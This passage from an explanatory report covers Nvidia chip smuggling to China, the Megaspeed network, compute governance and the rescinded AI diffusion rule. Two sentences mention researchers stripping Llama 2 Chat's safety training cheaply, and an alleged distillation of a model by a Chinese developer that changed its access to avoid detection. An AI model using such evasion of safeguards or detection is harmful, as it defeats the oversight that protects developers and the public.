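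US prosecutions provide firmer evidence that smuggling on this scale was possible. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that in March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, with diverting at least $2.5bn of servers to China. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that the group used fake equipment to deceive a US inspector. Super Micro suspended the three employees after the charges. Many of the B200 racks in the FT's investigation had come from Super Micro, although the FT found no sign that the company knew where they were going.

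Four other cases, filed between November 2025 and October 2026, involve about $974m of chips and servers, according to *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026). Prosecutors have charged eleven people, and two have pleaded guilty. In each case, a front company bought the hardware legally from US suppliers and a broker in South-East Asia redirected it. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) counts five prosecutions, probably because it includes the Super Micro case.

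Together the cases come to nearly $3.5bn. Most of that is still alleged, and the cases cover a longer period than the FT's three months, so they cannot directly confirm its $1bn figure. But they make a total of that size quite believable. They also undermine Nvidia's position in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

### From Inspur to Megaspeed

In November 2026 the FT published a second investigation, which followed chips through a network of companies. It concerned Alice Huang and her former company, the Singapore neocloud Megaspeed. *Alice Huang's links to the chip underworld* (2026), the FT's text as carried by The Business Times, says the reporters spoke to more than a dozen people who knew the operations and traced links through hundreds of corporate filings. They concluded that the businesses had together made billions of dollars from moving Nvidia chips into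 China, though some may not have known about the whole operation.

The chain began with Inspur, a Chinese company that built Nvidia's chips into servers. The United States put Inspur on the entity list in March 2023 for allegedly helping China's military, but not Inspur's partly owned subsidiary in California. Inspur renamed the subsidiary Aivres, which kept buying from Nvidia. Folha's *Alice Huang, caso de ex-CEO da Nvidia, conectava empresas* (2026), a Portuguese version of the FT article, cites one person with direct knowledge who said some people inside Nvidia questioned whether Aivres should qualify as a partner. Nvidia concluded that Aivres met its compliance requirements.

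Aivres still had to show that its own customers were not Chinese. Several people told the FT that some of Inspur's Chinese clients therefore turned to Century Huatong, an online gaming group that had started investing in data centres. People at Century Huatong and their business associates settled on an offshore shell company, presented as a neocloud, that would not trigger the US restrictions. In the FT's account, this led to Megaspeed, which became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. The FT also connected the network to an alleged member of Prince Group, which it described as an alleged Cambodian criminal enterprise.

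Nvidia's checks look weak in this account. The FT reported that Nvidia requires such customers to provide at least three years of corporate records and proof that their owners and managers are not mostly Chinese. But Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023, and Nvidia approved it within four days, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Megaspeed may have relied on an older company's records. BIS lists "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed's Singapore business, which suggests a corporate predecessor.

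Other news organisations later found equipment in the Chinese part of the network. Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) cites financing records from a Chinese central-bank registry that list up to 764 servers and modules at companies linked to Alice Huang. Much of the hardware was at a Shanghai data centre that Century Huatong had developed, according to China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026).

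One entry in the records allows a reasonable guess at which chips were involved, though the records do not name a banned chip. It lists 1,024 processors with a combined computing power of 989 petaflops, or about 966 trillion operations a second each. That is close to the H100's dense 16-bit speed of 989 trillion and far above the H20's. The chips could have been H100s or H200s, neither of which Nvidia could then sell in China. They could equally have been H800s, which are just as fast and were legal to export until October 2023. The financing dates from 2024, but the chips could have arrived earlier.

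Bloomberg has stronger evidence of diversion. It reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Washington has never allowed Nvidia to sell full-strength Blackwell data-centre chips in China. Unless the Shanghai chips were weaker versions made for the Chinese market, someone probably broke US law to get them there.

### What US officials allege

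US officials have alleged that the network diverted about 240,000 chips worth $7.5bn, far more than appears in the FT's published contracts. The implied price of about $31,000 a chip is realistic, but EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) notes that the network supplied either chips or access to their computing power, and that it was not clear how much hardware had physically reached China. This matters legally because renting a chip in Malaysia to a Chinese customer was generally lawful before November 2026, yet that chip would still count towards the $7.5bn.

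The New York Times first reported the espionage allegation against Alice Huang in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) acknowledges in *Alice Huang chip network*. Beijing has called the allegation a "smear". The FT's findings about her business connections do not depend on whether it is correct.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that it complies with all applicable laws and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. Nvidia told a White House official that it had cut Megaspeed off that year, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported $787m of Nvidia chips afterwards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Those imports cast doubt on how effective the cut-off was, but they do not establish that the chips went on to China.

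The Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the entity list on 23 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will presume that it should refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the decision cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not find that any took place.

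The Justice Department took over the Megaspeed case from the Commerce Department and was still conducting a criminal investigation in November, according to a New York Times report cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). As of early December, prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang.

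## Can control of chips shape frontier AI development?

Compute governance means using control over chips and data centres to influence who develops powerful AI, and how. Chinese companies worked hard to rent or smuggle Nvidia chips, so the chips clearly matter to them. It is less clear whether restricting the chips changes who develops the most capable ("frontier") AI models, or how safely they are developed. The evidence up to December 2026 suggests that chip controls can slow Chinese developers without stopping them. There is much less evidence that the controls make AI safer.

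### The case for controlling computing power

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that developers have improved their models largely by using more computing power, or compute. The amount used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, and grew by a factor of roughly 350 million in 13 years. Performance per dollar doubled only every two years or more, so most of the growth came from spending more on larger clusters. A developer that cannot get many chips will therefore struggle to keep up.

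Chips are also easier to control than the other inputs to AI. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset at almost no cost, but two developers cannot use the same chip at the same time, and its owner can refuse access. Officials can count chips and measure their performance. Large clusters are hard to hide because they draw tens of megawatts of power. Very few companies can supply the hardware. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, and TSMC relied on lithography machines that only ASML produced.

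Sastry and colleagues did not all support the policies they described, and their paper gives several reasons why controls might fail. The most important is that algorithms improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. A limit on chips can delay a country in building a model as good as today's best, but probably not for long. It has a more lasting effect on who leads, because the best models at any time still tend to need the most compute.

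Some dangerous models may need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-4. Researchers used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a model that anyone could download. Export controls on large clusters would not have affected either project.

### Slowing a rival and making AI safer

Supporters of chip controls often present them as a way both to keep China behind and to reduce the risks from AI. The American export rules mainly serve the first aim, as BIS's stated concerns about military use and surveillance suggest. The rules do not require any developer, Chinese or American, to test a model before releasing it.

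Governments can also base safety rules on compute. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to notify the government when they trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues discuss stronger measures, such as an international registry of AI chips and a requirement that several parties approve a risky training run. Unlike export controls, which constrain foreign competitors, these measures would constrain the leading developers themselves.

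Slowing China could still improve safety if American companies used the extra time to be more careful, but the export rules don't require them to. The controls could also make safety harder to achieve. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying chips to China gives it more reason to build a supply chain without American involvement. If China succeeded, the United States would no longer be able to use chips to enforce a later agreement on dangerous models.

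In an interview recorded in October 2026, Huang called the restrictions "a mistake" that would be hard to undo and said that anyone who cared about AI safety must open dialogues with China (Carbonaro, 2026, *Jensen Huang’s defense of China under scrutiny after alleged spy affair*). Nvidia would profit from looser controls, and the US and Chinese governments can discuss safety whether or not Nvidia sells chips in China. But he had a point that chip disputes can make those discussions harder.

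### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, the broadest attempt at compute governance. The rule would have extended licensing from China and a few dozen other countries to most of the world. The administration wanted to stop China from getting chips through third countries and to keep the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries, while still letting American companies sell abroad.

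Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread*, describes three tiers of countries:

- Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, kept essentially unrestricted access.
- Most other countries faced a national quota of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, which could double if the government signed an agreement with Washington.
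- China and other adversaries remained effectively barred.

BIS set the quotas in total processing performance, the measure it already used for individual chips. Each middle-tier country could import chips totalling 790 million units of processing performance between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). That is equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Weaker chips such as the H20 did not count towards the quota. Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced GPUs were also exempt from the quota and needed no licence, according to The National (2025).

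The quotas were less strict than they looked, because companies could apply for trusted status and import chips that didn't count towards them. An American cloud company with this status had to keep at least half its computing power in the United States. It could put up to a quarter outside the top-tier countries, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million advanced chips could have placed 70,000 in India, for example, which is more than India's whole quota. The rule would have pushed middle-tier countries towards renting computing power from American companies, which Washington could supervise more easily than foreign ones.

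The rule also controlled exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without paying to train it, so limiting chips would achieve less if the weights of the best models leaked. The control covered only models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a level no existing model had reached. It exempted models whose developers publish their weights, and the threshold would rise as those models improved.

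Most of the requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. Companies had a year to meet some of the security standards, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

### Objections to the rule and its withdrawal

Nvidia usually left public lobbying to trade associations, as Fortune (2025) noted, but this time it attacked the rule directly. Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and said it would restrict mainstream computing under the guise of an anti-China measure. John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, complained that the government had consulted industry too little and was "ceding strategic markets to our competitors", according to *Outgoing US government upsets everyone*. Their main strategic argument was that countries facing quotas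 would buy Chinese chips instead.

Officials replied that China had few chips to sell. Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips, and Chinese companies were still importing and smuggling American ones for use at home. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, supported the rule's approach in the Wall Street Journal. Winter-Levy thought much of the reasoning behind the rule was sound, but he found it highly complex and warned that it could offend the many NATO members in the middle tier.

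The officials had the better argument in the short run, because countries could not switch to Chinese chips that China was unable to export. American leverage would shrink, however, as Chinese production grew. The diplomatic objection was harder to answer, and the Trump administration cited it when withdrawing the rule on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

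The administration continued to pursue compute governance. On the same day, BIS issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and warned of possible consequences for letting American chips be used to train Chinese models. It promised a replacement rule, and in November 2026 it limited remote access by Chinese companies. The government never enforced the diffusion rule, so no one can tell from experience whether quotas would have worked.

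The following week the FT reported that Huang, at a trade show in Taipei, had called the export controls as a whole "a failure" and said the assumptions behind the diffusion rule had proved "fundamentally flawed". He argued that the controls had given Chinese chipmakers the energy and government support to develop faster.

### The argument over Chinese dependence

Huang had made much the same case to the FT in May 2023, seven months after the first controls. He said that if Chinese companies cannot buy American chips, "they'll just build it themselves", and warned that losing the Chinese market would do enormous damage to American technology companies.

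Selling Nvidia chips to China gives Chinese developers more computing power now, but it may also take customers from Huawei and keep developers on Nvidia's software. If the United States blocks those sales, Chinese developers have less computing power now, but the ban shields Huawei from Nvidia's competition. Which policy is better for the United States depends on how quickly Chinese chipmakers can improve and whether American sales would slow them down.

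The Trump administration adopted part of Huang's reasoning in the summer of 2025, when it cleared the H20 and Lutnick talked of making Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, examined that idea in an August opinion article for the FT, *Trump wants China "addicted" to Nvidia chips. Beijing has other ideas*. He observed that Beijing responded by ordering an investigation of the chips, even though the reversal looked like a straightforward win for China. Nvidia could restart sales only if it convinced Beijing that the chips were safe.

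The dependence argument has a serious problem, because keeping China dependent on American chips requires Beijing's cooperation, and Beijing has good reason to withhold it. Chinese officials can protect Huawei from Nvidia by discouraging imports, and they did so as soon as Washington allowed the sales. American permission may still have slowed Huawei in 2024, when Chinese companies freely bought about a million H20s.

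Huang went further in November 2025, telling the FT at its Future of AI Summit in London that "China is going to win the AI race". He complained that American states might produce "50 new regulations", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025), and pointed to China's cheaper energy. Within hours he said in an Nvidia statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America", as Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks* reported. Neither remark is good evidence about export controls, because both were loose predictions by an executive with a large commercial interest, and the first rested mainly on energy and regulation.

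### How far Chinese chips have replaced Nvidia's

Huang's market share figures seem to offer only limited support for his 2023 prediction. In May 2025 he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and in October he said it had fallen to zero. But Nvidia's total revenue from China rose by about two-thirds in the year to January 2025, so its share could have fallen during that time only if its competitors were growing even faster. The drop to zero came after both governments had restricted the H20, so it reflects political decisions more than the quality of Chinese chips. The drop was also temporary, since Nvidia later sold H200 chips to China.

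Estimates of Chinese output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year, well under half of what SemiAnalysis had expected it to sell in 2024. In August the FT reported that Chinese chipmakers planned to triple the country's output of AI processors in 2026, with new factories dedicated to Huawei's chips. Three times Kessler's figure would be 600,000 chips, still fewer than the number of H20s that analysts think Nvidia sold in China in 2024. Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so equipment restrictions are an important reason Chinese chips remain scarce.

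Quality has also been a problem, at least for training. The FT reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed its R2 model after failing to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), the FT cited three people who said Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use the chips after the success of its R1 model. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* added that Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team could not complete a successful run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips to run the model.

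DeepSeek's failure with Huawei chips is strong evidence that Chinese developers could not simply switch suppliers in 2025. DeepSeek is one of China's most capable developers, and it had both official encouragement and Huawei's help. The failure does not show that the problem is permanent. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that a US-based researcher told the FT that Chinese chips would catch up and that it was "a matter of time".

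DeepSeek kept working with Chinese chipmakers. A week after the FT's report, it released V3.1, which it had optimised for Chinese chips (Goldman, 2025, *China’s DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*). According to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*, DeepSeek later gave Chinese chipmakers, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to V4 so they could prepare their hardware to run it. This probably made Chinese chips more useful for running models, but it doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to train V4.

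### Why a narrow gap does not show that controls failed

A large gap in computing power can cause a fairly short delay. Suppose American developers keep doubling their training compute every six months, and a Chinese developer always has a quarter as much. It can match each American training run a year later, after two doublings. With a tenth as much compute, it would be about 20 months behind. Better algorithms would shorten either delay. Critics often cite strong Chinese models as proof that the controls do not work, but a model that trails by several months is compatible with controls that have substantially cut its developer's computing power.

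Chinese developers may also have narrowed the gap by getting around the controls. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Yu (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that the model came close to leading American systems despite Moonshot's comparatively limited computing resources. Within days, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a restricted Blackwell chip, and had used more such servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

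Kratsios also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. He said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model and changed how it accessed the model to avoid detection, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He did not publish proof, and Huang disagreed with him, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House*. Renting chips in Thailand was generally legal at the time, so the alleged purchase of servers is the more serious claim under export law.

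If Kratsios was right, Kimi K3 is poor evidence that frontier developers can manage without advanced American chips. It would instead show that enforcement was weak and that limits on chips do little to stop a developer from learning from American models over the internet. Export officials can try to improve enforcement by tracing servers, but only the American developers can block distillation on their own services.

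### Why scarcity does not show that controls worked

The best recent evidence that overseas chips matter comes from Chinese developers' own plans. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

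Other companies acted as if they shared this worry. The Business Times reported in *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026), citing three people, that several companies contacted foreign data centres about reserving Nvidia capacity shortly before the remote-access rule, and that a major Chinese cloud provider discussed doing so. This slightly supports Moonshot's estimate, because companies would have less reason to reserve foreign chips if Chinese ones served them equally well.

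Moonshot's estimate is a forecast from unnamed sources, and it assumes a complete loss of access, which the November rule does not impose. Moonshot might also find ways to use its remaining chips better.

A delay at its competitor Z.AI shows how hard it is to separate the causes of such delays. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (its learned numbers), in November 2026. One person told The Business Times that it missed that date partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027, but it had taken effect only a week before the report, so it cannot explain why Z.AI was already late. Meanwhile, the company released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design lets this model match others three or four times its size. A shortage of chips can encourage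 this kind of efficiency, though developers with plenty of chips want it too.

Beijing has also caused part of the shortage by discouraging purchases of the H20 and holding up imports of the H200. Chinese developers could have used those chips, which American export controls did not keep out of China.
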